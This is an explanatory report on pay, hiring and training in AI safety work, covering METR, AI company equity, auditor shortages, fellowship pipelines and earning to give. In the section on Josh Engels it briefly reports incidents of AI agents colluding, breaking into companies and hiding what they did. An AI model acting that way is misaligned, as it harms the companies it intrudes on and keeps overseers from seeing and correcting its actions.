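Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic receive equity like their colleagues, but it's less clear whether they receive as much. The companies don't publish pay by team, and Epoch AI's estimate for ordinary researchers doesn't separate safety staff from others. The salaries in OpenAI's three safety adverts all start at $295,000, which suggests that its safety teams share a pay scale but doesn't show how that scale compares with pay in the rest of the company.

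AI companies probably pay safety researchers about as much as other researchers in ordinary research jobs. Many safety researchers could also work on making models more capable, so a company that paid its safety team much less would risk losing people to its other teams. There is less reason to expect equal pay at the very top, because competitors will pay most for knowledge that makes their own products more capable, and much safety research is already public. The $100 million offers that Meta allegedly made were part of its effort to build what it calls personal superintelligence. Some safety specialists can still earn very high salaries, with Anthropic's range going up to $850,000.

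### One researcher over four years

Suppose a researcher has offers from a low-paying charity, METR and an AI company. The charity offers $100,000 a year, the bottom of the range for the workshop job. METR and the AI company each offer a salary of $400,000, which is close to the middle of both METR's range for researchers and OpenAI's range for alignment jobs.

The AI company also offers shares worth $600,000 a year at the price on the day of the grant, an amount assumed here to bring total compensation to Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 million. The four-year grant is worth $2.4 million at that price, or $7.2 million if the share price triples and the researcher keeps all the shares. Anthropic's share price seems to have roughly tripled between early 2026 and the company's listing.

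The next table adds a postdoc earning $50,000 and an AISI researcher earning £130,000 ($169,000) for comparison. It leaves out taxes, pensions, bonuses, pay rises and Anthropic's donation match.

| Employer | Four years' salary | Equity when granted | Total when granted | Total if the share price triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University (postdoc) | $200,000 | None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Low-paying charity | $400,000 | None | $400,000 | $400,000 |
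| AISI | $676,000 | None | $676,000 | $676,000 |
| METR | $1.6 million | None | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| AI company | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | $4 million | $8.8 million |

METR and the AI company pay the same salary, but the AI company's total is 2.5 times as large at the share price on the grant date, and 5.5 times as large if that price triples. METR in turn pays four times as much as the low-paying safety charity. If METR offered the researcher the top of its range, its total would rise to about $2 million, half the AI company's total at the grant-date price.

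The result also depends on when the researcher sells. If they sold each year's shares as soon as they vested, and the price tripled just before the last quarter of the shares vested, they would receive $3.6 million from the shares and $5.2 million in total. If the price instead halved soon after the grant and stayed there, the total would be $2.8 million. If the shares became worthless, the researcher would earn the same as at METR.

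Someone who joins Anthropic now can't count on the share price tripling again, which would value the company at about $4.5 trillion. But many current employees received their shares when the price was much lower. In the example, a researcher who left for METR after two years, once the price had tripled, would give up unvested shares worth $3.6 million, or nine years of the METR salary.

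## What higher or lower pay does to hiring

Some researchers accept a pay cut when they change jobs. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time. Economists call the pay that people give up for work they prefer a compensating differential. The term also covers the extra pay that firms offer for night shifts or dangerous work. A charity can pay below the market rate and still hire excellent people if enough of them value its work.

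How far below an AI company's salary a charity can pay depends on how many people it wants to hire. Suppose 100 researchers are qualified for a certain kind of safety work, and each could earn $1 million at an AI company. To work at a charity, ten would take a 60% pay cut, 20 would take a 30% cut, and 70 would take no cut. A charity that wants ten researchers can offer $400,000. One that wants 25 has to offer $700,000, because only ten would come for less.

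### How much pay people give up

The best-known evidence on scientists is *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and, for those with several job offers, compared the offers each one held. Jobs that gave researchers more freedom to follow their own interests and publish the results paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less.

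The discount appeared only in comparisons of offers made to the same person. For example, a brilliant biologist might have offers of $80,000 from a firm that allows publication and $100,000 from one that doesn't, while an average biologist has a single offer of $60,000 from another firm that doesn't. Both kinds of firm offer $80,000 on average, so the averages show no discount, even though the brilliant biologist would give up $20,000 to be able to publish.

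The direction of Stern's result probably carries over to AI safety better than its size. Publishing helps a scientist's career, so the biologists may have accepted part of the discount in order to earn more later. A quarter off Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 million for company researchers also leaves $750,000, far above METR's advertised maximum, so METR needs people with a much stronger preference for its work than Stern's typical biologist had for science.

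A stated social purpose can also attract applicants. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real firm and hired people for short-term work, telling some job seekers that the firm was socially oriented. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019) reports that this raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and better. But few of them were choosing a career. The alternative was also a firm with no social message, whereas a safety researcher who turns down a charity may be joining a safety team at Anthropic, which also appeals to people who worry about AI and offers them equity.

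Being a nonprofit doesn't by itself let an employer pay less. Laura Leete used the 1990 US census to compare nonprofit and for-profit workers in similar jobs and industries, and found almost no difference in pay across the economy, though nonprofits paid less in some industries and more in others. Anthropic's advertised salaries for safety research are no lower than OpenAI's, even though safety-minded people might be expected to accept less at Anthropic. Perhaps Anthropic has to compete for a smaller group of candidates, or finds that committed staff are worth more.

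### Higher pay and the kind of person who applies

Many charities worry that high salaries attract people who care mainly about money. Two field experiments tested this and reached different answers.

Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a Mexican government programme recruiting staff for poor areas. The programme advertised 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others, choosing the sites at random. The higher salary drew applicants who had higher test scores and better-paid previous jobs, and who were at least as interested in public service. People were also more likely to accept an offer at the higher salary. The economists estimated that a 10% pay rise would increase the number of people willing to take the job by about 20%.

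Erika Deserranno's experiment in Uganda varied what villagers heard about the likely earnings of a new job as a community health promoter. Higher expected earnings brought more applicants and filled more vacancies, but they put off people with the strongest wish to help others. Those people stayed longer and did better work when they got the job. Deserranno argues that villagers didn't know what the job involved, so they took high earnings as a sign that it was more about making money than helping the community.

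If that explanation is right, high pay is more likely to mislead people applying to a new charity than people applying to one with a public record. METR's applicants can read its research, and they know that companies would pay them more. Neither experiment involved people who could earn a million dollars elsewhere, so the experiments are better evidence of how people interpret a salary than of how much METR should offer.

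### Arguments over pay policy

Paying close to the market rate lets a charity consider people who like its work but can't or won't take a large pay cut to do it. A researcher with children and student debt may have to refuse a $100,000 job that an equally committed colleague with family money can take, so low pay partly selects for wealth. Helping with particular costs, such as childcare, would be cheaper than raising everyone's salary, but the charity would have to ask applicants about their private lives, and it wouldn't help recruit someone who simply thinks the pay cut is too large.

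Higher pay should also help charities keep more staff who might leave for companies, but no charity can match a fast-growing company's equity. Some people leave for other reasons, including more computing power and the chance to influence how a company builds its models. A raise from $200,000 to $400,000 could keep someone who wants to stay but is unhappy about their rent, though it will do little to keep someone who could earn several million at a company.

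Raising pay to attract new staff can cost much more than their salaries. In the earlier example, a charity with ten researchers at $400,000 spends $4 million a year on them. If it raises everyone to $700,000 to attract 15 more, it spends $17.5 million. The increase comes to $900,000 a year for each new researcher, though each earns only $700,000. The charity could pay only the newcomers more, but the people who joined first, often the most committed, would then earn the least. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on what else the money could buy. It probably is for a well-funded group with important work that nobody is doing, but probably not for a small group that would have to cancel other projects.

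Defenders of lower pay also think that accepting it tests an applicant's commitment, which matters in a field where results are hard to measure. The Ugandan experiment gives this view some support. But even at $400,000, METR's staff make a large sacrifice because they receive no equity, so the test remains. Charities can also judge commitment from an applicant's past work and trial projects.

Another objection is that charities bid against each other. If METR raises a salary to hire someone from Apollo Research, the field pays more but has no more researchers. Higher pay gives the field more people only when it draws them from outside or keeps them from leaving. Charities couldn't easily agree to cap pay or avoid hiring each other's staff, because such agreements can break US antitrust law, even when the employers are nonprofits. A large funder could hold pay down by refusing to support high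 salaries, but Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more.

Donors may distrust a charity that pays its staff several times what they earn. Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy tested a related attitude by sending appeals to 40,000 potential donors. When the letter said that another donor had already covered the charity's overheads, nearly 9% gave, compared with under 5% for the other versions. Researchers' salaries aren't overheads in the usual sense, since the research is what the charity produces. Groups that rely on small gifts from the public have more reason to worry about donors' reactions than groups backed by the large funders that pay for most safety work, because those funders know what AI companies offer.

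### METR's search for staff

METR pays more than most safety charities and still can't find enough people. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs it, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of suitable people was holding it back. It then had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. Barnes would like METR to be many times larger. Neev Parikh, one of its researchers, said the shortage limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how AI models reason internally.

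Barnes had earlier written that fundraising limited recruitment because company pay had risen so steeply. Both statements can be true if METR has enough money to hire every good candidate who would accept its current salaries, but not enough to match companies' total compensation.

Many economists would say that an employer who can't fill jobs at $500,000 should offer more. Higher pay would probably bring METR some researchers from AI companies, but nobody outside METR knows how many. The pool of people who can design a convincing test of a leading AI model is small and takes years to enlarge. METR could learn a lot by asking the people who turned it down whether another $200,000 would have changed their minds.

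METR's late-summer hires show that some people will move without a raise. Benton and Engels came from the safety teams of two leading companies, and Ryan Greenblatt, known for his research at Redwood Research, followed them. METR had advertised the same salary range for researchers since March, so a change in that range can't explain why Benton and Engels moved when they did.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives reasons for leaving that have nothing to do with pay. He thinks companies may soon build systems much more intelligent than people, and that competition makes them all spend too little on safety. His biggest worry about the present arrangement is that outsiders can't see what is happening, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. At METR he wants to show that independent checks are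 possible, so that companies have more reason to accept them.

Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and said he had enjoyed his job at Google DeepMind. He left because he thought the risk from AI had become too high, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. He was frightened by how likely he thought it was that AI systems would do enormous harm within five years. Recent incidents in which AI agents colluded, broke into companies and hid what they were doing added to his concern. At METR he planned to study why models come to pursue the wrong goals and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

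Danger alone can't explain why both men left, though both give it as their reason. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it, and only a few of them have gone to METR. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped, because less careful people may replace them if they leave. No METR salary would remove that reason to stay. Benton and Engels seem to have concluded that outside scrutiny was now more useful.

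Leaving an AI company had also become less of a setback to a researcher's work. People outside the companies used to have much poorer access to the newest models, but in September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the same level as its own employees.

Sufficient pay may still have been a condition of their leaving. It is easier to leave Google for $400,000 than for $100,000, and easier still for someone who already owns valuable shares. Neither account includes the person's old or new pay, or how much equity he had kept. People who leave on principle also have a reason to explain their choice in public, while people who stay for the money rarely do so. The cases show that METR can recruit some researchers without matching company equity, but not that it could have done so at half the salary.

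Chris Painter, METR's president, suspects that more company employees would join METR if governments set clear rules for evaluating AI, because METR could then offer them a recognised role in a system of regulation.

### Moves between charities, funders and companies

Experienced people also move from funders and charities to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years at the same funder writing about the risk that AI systems might seek power, joined later that year to work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, previously worked at MIRI, a research charity.

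Barnes listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent several years on technical safety work. Twenty-one came from its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nine from universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there were probably about as many again who were less clear cases or whom she was unsure about. Losing nine people is still serious for organisations that often have only a few dozen staff.

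Barnes made the list to answer a complaint that METR grows by hiring people whom other safety groups need. She said that only two or three of METR's staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before they joined, and that she tries not to pull people away from other good work. A critic replied by naming 14 METR employees who had been around the field for years and would probably have worked on another safety project if METR hadn't existed. Barnes answered that many of them had been students or had worked in policy or grantmaking, but she conceded that an earlier version of her claim had been too strong.

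The two sides were mostly counting different things. Barnes counted people who left a technical safety job, while the critic counted people who would otherwise have done something useful for the field. The critic's measure is closer to what matters, but it requires guessing what each person would have done. For example, a student who had attended safety fellowships might have joined another charity or gone to OpenAI. Non-technical jobs are also hard to fill, and some people in the field think good managers, founders and communicators are scarcer than researchers.

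METR's recent hires include Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI at Coefficient Giving since at least 2018, and Kit Harris, who spent seven years at the grantmaker Longview. If a lack of grantmakers leaves good projects unfunded, moves like these have a downside that doesn't show up in a count of technical researchers. Greenblatt's arrival may also have been a loss to Redwood. Engels is a clearer gain for independent organisations, since he had offers from two other companies. Whether his move makes the world safer depends on what he would have done inside Google.

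People who want evaluators to be independent worry about careers that move repeatedly between AI companies, research centres, funders and evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes the career of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre and directed Longview's AI programme. Hedley now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations that wants AI companies to use independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity, argues that the forum's members are too closely tied to the industry and to effective altruist donors to be independent. A career like Hedley's teaches an evaluator what to look for inside a company, and it isn't evidence of a biased report, but it does mean that evaluators may be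 judging former colleagues and possible future employers.

### The shortage of auditors

New laws could make the competition for these people much fiercer. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that safety-minded lawmakers and researchers increasingly want outside organisations to audit AI companies, but too few people have the skills. Illinois passed a law in July that requires auditors to check whether companies keep their own safety promises. A bill in Massachusetts would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If the bill covered five companies, it would require about 15 of these evaluations and five compliance audits a year.

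METR already does similar work when companies invite it, and six of its staff were due to get access like that of company employees in October. Its 35 people could not take on all the new work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related questions about corporate governance. Training more people may take longer than supporters of the bills expect. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but thought it could be done with a determined effort.

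Compulsory audits might let auditors offer higher salaries, funded by fees from the companies they audit, without asking donors for more. In finance, private firms already audit companies that sell shares to the public. But at first, higher salaries would mostly move the same few experts between employers, and METR would have to drop its ban on company money or find another funder.

The pay gap also threatens evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's conflict-of-interest rules misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives a hypothetical case in which a company offers an evaluator four times his salary plus equity while he is assessing it, and he writes a favourable report. An offer of that size is plausible. Paying evaluators more would weaken the temptation,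 and a ban on joining a company soon after assessing it would address the problem more directly.

Stricter rules would also make auditors harder to find. Someone who has just left Anthropic's safety team knows better than almost anyone where to look for problems there, but a rule against auditing a recent employer would keep that person from assessing Anthropic for a year or more. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the evaluations itself while independent auditors train and hire enough people to take over.

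## How people enter the field, and where they are held up

Training programmes will produce about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, according to an estimate by the fieldbuilding groups Kairos and Constellation that 80,000 Hours reports. That is more than worked in the entire field a year earlier, by the best available count. METR and other groups still can't find the staff they want, largely because they need experienced researchers and most fellows are beginners.

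### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese, whose counts 80,000 Hours relies on, estimated that 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. These totals imply growth of 40% a year, but some of the increase comes from organisations the earlier count missed. Trend lines fitted to the newer data show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%.

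McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work. For earlier years, he assumed every organisation had always been its present size. This puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began, and understates how fast the field grew.

The 2025 count is too low for some groups and too high for others. It lists ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, but a staff member there thought only about a quarter of the work concerned advanced AI. It also omits many Chinese groups and academics who do relevant research without calling it AI safety. Company teams are especially hard to count from outside. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk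 Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, guessed that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full-time on making AI go well. This higher figure may include kinds of work that McAleese didn't count, so it doesn't show that the field doubled in a year.

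### From a first course to a senior post

Many newcomers start with a university group or a course. BlueDot Impact's courses are free, take 25 to 40 hours and have reached more than 10,000 people. The organization has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. ML4Good runs about 12 short, intensive bootcamps a year. AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that work with a mentor on a research project for several weeks.

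Fellowships come next, and they are much harder to enter. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, according to an internal MATS analysis (2026). About 600 reached the last stage, where mentors choose whom to work with, and about 120 received offers. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work together, had 240 applicants for 14 PhD fellowships. Applications had risen 35% in a year, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

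The table compares programmes for which figures are available, with pounds converted at $1.30. The results come from the programmes themselves, except for AI Safety Camp's, which come from an assessment it commissioned.

| Programme | Applicants | Places | Cost per place | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 450 | 342 | $570 | Share working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37% |
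| ML4Good bootcamp | 130–150 | About 20 | €1,500 | No figure |
| AI Safety Camp | No figure | About 100 a year | $600–$3,000 | 5–10% became researchers because of it |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,200 | 120 | $40,800 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
| Cooperative AI PhD fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | No figure | No figure |

A fellowship can lead directly to a job. In a call for applications, which Granted AI reposted as *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, Anthropic says that over 40% of its first group of fellows joined the company full-time. Others do another fellowship first. Christopher Clay traced 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a programme in Cambridge.

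Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working on AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, while 4.5% were at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He judged by eye who counted as working on safety, and he could trace only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

Competition for a first job can be even fiercer. One organisation received 670 applications for a post running special projects, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026). The article draws on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven people who lead its organisations or help them recruit. One interviewee said a CV might get 30 seconds of attention.

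Policy and operations jobs have fewer training routes than research jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that programmes will train only about 300 fellows outside research in 2026. Most participants in a Kairos fellowship for university group organisers have gone into research, although their organising experience would suit them to fieldbuilding. MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026, when it also moved to three fellowships a year.

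There is no standard route into senior posts. Some people create their own posts. Kidd reports that 10% of those who took part in MATS before 2025 have founded a safety organisation or team, such as Apollo Research. In November 2025 he was raising money for a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers.

### What one additional researcher costs

A donor who pays for training wants to bring in people who would not otherwise have entered the field. The most careful public attempt to count them is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin. They followed 101 participants from three camps and found that 21 first published on AI or AI safety afterwards. Excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

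From this, Arb Research estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became additional researchers, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. Its survey supports a more pessimistic estimate. Four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, and if none of the people who didn't respond would have said so, the rate falls to 1.6%. At that rate, each additional researcher would cost between $38,000 and $188,000, depending on the camp's budget. The camp's organisers paid for the study, and one of Arb's founders was among the alumni who called the camp pivotal. Publishing once also doesn't make someone a full-time researcher.

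The cost per new AI safety worker from BlueDot's 2022 course depends heavily on how many of them are credited to the course. Afterwards, 105 more participants were working on AI safety than before, at a cost of about $1,900 each. But BlueDot thought the course was directly responsible for only about 20 of them, which raises the cost to about $9,800 each. Neither figure includes the fellowships and grants that many of these people needed later.

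MATS costs more per person, and nobody has measured how many of its fellows would have entered the field anyway. The replaceability of its graduates matters too. The cost of an additional researcher is therefore:

*cost per place ÷ (share of fellows who enter because of the programme × share of their jobs that nobody equally good would have filled)*

The next table applies this to $40,800, Kidd's November 2025 figure for the cost of each extra MATS fellow. The percentages are illustrative.

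| Fellows who enter because of MATS | Nobody equally good for any of the jobs | Nobody equally good for half of the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $82,000 | $163,000 |
| 25% | $163,000 | $326,000 |
| 10% | $408,000 | $816,000 |

Dividing the cost by the 75% of alumni who work in the field would give only $54,000. The middle row seems a reasonable guess. By that estimate, an additional researcher would cost between about six months' and a little over a year's pay at the bottom of METR's range. That could still be good value if the person stays for a decade.

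### Why reported results overstate the effect

Many fellows would probably have entered the field without a fellowship, as Laura Thomas-Walters, a specialist in evaluation, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. None of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role.

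Surveys make the problem worse, because people with good news are more likely to reply. Several programmes can also count the same person as a success. About a fifth of the people in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who only just got into a programme with people who only just missed out. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a gap in their later careers would mostly reflect the programme. Records at MATS suggest this would work. MATS reports that, across three rounds, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, and that a coding test that helped people get in didn't predict those ratings at all. Mentors rated only the fellows who got in, which makes any link between applications and ratings look weaker, but the order of applicants near the cut-off is probably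 close to chance.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to help people progress faster. In an earlier survey, 24% of alumni said it had brought a publication forward by at least a month. He also thinks Coefficient Giving has assessed MATS in detail without publishing the results. Another commenter, who works with ML4Good, objected that bootcamps exist mostly for their three best participants, whom a study of borderline applicants would miss. Thomas-Walters answered that the very best applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help. Both could be right, since a programme might barely change an outstanding person's chances of getting a job but still help them found an organisation years earlier.

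### What employers told MATS

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. They described many talented juniors arriving at organisations that had nobody to train them. A senior researcher can guide only a few people before supervision suffers, and an organisation that hires too fast can overwhelm the seniors it has. Even groups with enough money faced these limits. At some large organisations, however, staff could have supervised more people but internal rules limited hiring.

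Employers are extremely selective. They look for people who can choose their own research questions, work with little guidance and contribute almost immediately, which usually means people with years of experience. They especially want "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and how large a project should be. This ability is hard to teach or to judge from a CV.

Employers therefore give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, than to qualifications, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references help little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A known safety researcher who has supervised many fellows, however, can compare the candidate with the others.

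Automation is making things harder for juniors. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents took over writing entire features. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from an agent, while juniors often accept it and leave others to rewrite it. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks. At the time, most still wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme, but a majority of the technical organisations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

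Fellowships can't easily prepare people for some jobs at AI companies. A safety measure in a commercial model has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and engineers can learn that work only inside a company. The companies usually fill these jobs with their own engineers. In policy, many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how a law gets made, and employers thought these candidates would learn this only by working in government.

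The employers disagreed about how long to test candidates. Some said a three-month fellowship was too short to show who could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. MATS recommends that mentors write a standard assessment of each fellow, that technical fellows practise on large shared codebases, and that policy fellows work in real government offices.

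The interviews are useful for showing what employers believe, but Teichman reports impressions rather than counts, and few interviewees worked in policy. MATS also raises money to run fellowships, so it benefits from the conclusion that employers need them. Nobody seems to have published data that would directly test whether there is a shortage, such as how long jobs stay unfilled and why hiring searches fail.

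### Why money is slow to produce supervisors

Suppose the field has 300 researchers who can train others, each can properly supervise two juniors at a time, and a junior needs three years to become independent. That gives 600 training places, of which 200 open each year. If 2,000 fellows finish their programmes in a year, only one in ten can get a place.

Half of the juniors go on to supervise others, and the rest leave or prefer to work alone. The number of supervisors grows from 300 to 600 after three years and to 1,200 after six. The field can grow quickly this way, but only over several years.

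Now suppose donors double the budget for junior salaries at the start. Organisations hire 1,200 juniors instead of 600, so each supervisor has four and each junior gets half as much attention. If only a quarter of them become supervisors, the field still gains 300 supervisors after three years. The extra money has paid for more junior work, but it hasn't made supervisors any less scarce.

MATS has more mentors per fellow than it used to. In the winter of 2023–24, it had 20 mentors for 63 fellows, or about three fellows per mentor. By summer 2026 it had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, though several mentors may share a fellow. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, and they won't give their time to fellows they don't rate highly. Kidd wrote in his reply to Thomas-Walters that "strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows."

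Money can also pay for higher salaries, which can attract some experienced people from companies and universities, and for good operations managers, who can take over work that keeps senior researchers from supervising. Research managers can do part of a supervisor's job without being outstanding researchers. In Pivotal Research's nine-week fellowship in London, each fellow meets weekly with a mentor to discuss the research, and separately with a research manager for help with planning, obstacles and careers (Pivotal Research, 2026). If this help let each supervisor in the example take three juniors without any loss of quality, the field would have 450 new supervisors after three years instead of 300.

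AI could ease the shortage or make it worse. A senior researcher who hands experiments to AI agents has more time for people, but also less need to hire a junior. If most seniors stop hiring juniors, fewer people will get the experience they need to become senior.

### Offices, conferences and forums

Much of the field works in a few shared buildings. Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley and LISA in London rent desks to several organisations and host visiting fellows. Pivotal runs its fellowship at LISA. MATS reports that it also held part of a 2024 programme there, in which fellows gave weekly short talks and heard from groups such as Apollo Research. In 2025 the policy research group GovAI also began offering desks and holding networking events in a new London office.

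A manager who works near a fellow for three months learns things that an interview would miss, such as whether the fellow finishes what they start and how they react when an experiment fails. People can also learn a little about each other at a weekend conference. FAR.AI's alignment workshops and a conference called The Curve bring together people from companies, nonprofits and universities, some of whom later start projects together.

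Anyone can publish research or criticise a well-known organisation on LessWrong and the EA Forum, even if they live far from Berkeley and London, and the organisation's leaders often reply. Thomas-Walters's audit prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment of its own results that it had previously used only in a funding application. A newcomer with no connections can build a reputation by posting there, although it takes a great deal of unpaid writing.

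These contacts matter to people's careers. Of the 123 alumni who responded to a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The respondents were probably more successful than average. References also help people get into MATS. A reference from someone at a safety organisation was more closely linked to selection than any other kind, but only modestly linked to how well mentors later rated the fellow.

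Trusted references save employers time and reduce the risk of a bad hire, which can be serious in a group of ten. Employers can also learn from a recommendation whether someone is careful with confidential information or cares about the work. But the people who give references mostly know others who have been through the same programmes, so references work best for people already in the network.

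### Whom the networks leave out

The career changers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, technology and healthcare. Many had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences. Five people involved in hiring described questions about applicants' values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events applicants had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. Three organisations admitted they found it hard to judge experience from elsewhere. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI safety.

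Hiring can also be slow for people nobody can vouch for. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others faced work trials of several days in another country, which is difficult for people with visa problems, young children or a job they can't leave. Unpaid projects and short fellowships favour people with savings. Seven of the 18 career changers no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had put their energy into their own projects.

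The interviewers found most of their interviewees through an earlier article about problems with hiring, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented. Employers have reason to be careful. One found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Recruiters have met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs, which some had apparently written with AI.

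Still, the complaints suggest that some of the shortage of senior people comes from how employers look for them. A former civil servant can't supervise research on the inner workings of AI models, but may be able to manage a team, run an office or deal with a legislature. Because the field is so young, employers who accept only experience gained within it will find few candidates with 15 years' experience.

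One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellows programme. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analysing problems. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer that could run such a scheme, but organisations could agree to recognise one another's tests. Kairos is building a database through which programmes can share information about applicants who consent, so that someone who narrowly misses a place at one organisation doesn't have to start again at the next.

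## Comparing a donation with a year of direct work

Long before AI safety had much money, people in effective altruism were arguing about whether to work for a cause or pay others to do it. In *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012), Jeff Kaufman wrote that the oldest full statement of the idea he could find was a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik, then a university student. A reader pointed him to an earlier discussion in a 1996 book by the philosopher Peter Unger.

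### The case for earning

Tomasik (2006), in *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*, imagines Alice, who beats ten other applicants to a job as campaign coordinator at an advocacy group. One of the others would also have done good work, so she adds only the difference between them. If Alice worked for a company instead and donated from her salary, someone else could also have done that job, but that person would probably have given little to charity. Nearly all of her donations would therefore be extra, and could pay for several new posts at the advocacy group.

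Tomasik adds that money stays useful if donors change their minds about what matters most. Earning first also leaves more career options open, because charities are glad to hire former management consultants, but a consultancy may be wary of a former animal activist.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, turned this reasoning into a philosophical argument. Sophie, a recent graduate, can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country for $50,000 a year. Or she can earn $150,000 in another career, live on $50,000 and donate the rest. MacAskill gives four reasons for the second choice, in this order:

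1. Her $100,000 would pay for two charity doctors, one to take her place and one more.
2. She can give to the best charity she knows of, but may not be able to get a job there. The best health programmes in poor countries do about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.
3. If she later decides that another cause is more important, she can redirect her donations much more easily than she could change careers.
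4. Someone else would take the charity job if she didn't. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, taking the job saves one extra life a week.

These advantages multiply. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the good done in the graduate's charity job would have happened anyway. On these guesses, earning to give is 40 times as good as the charity job (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

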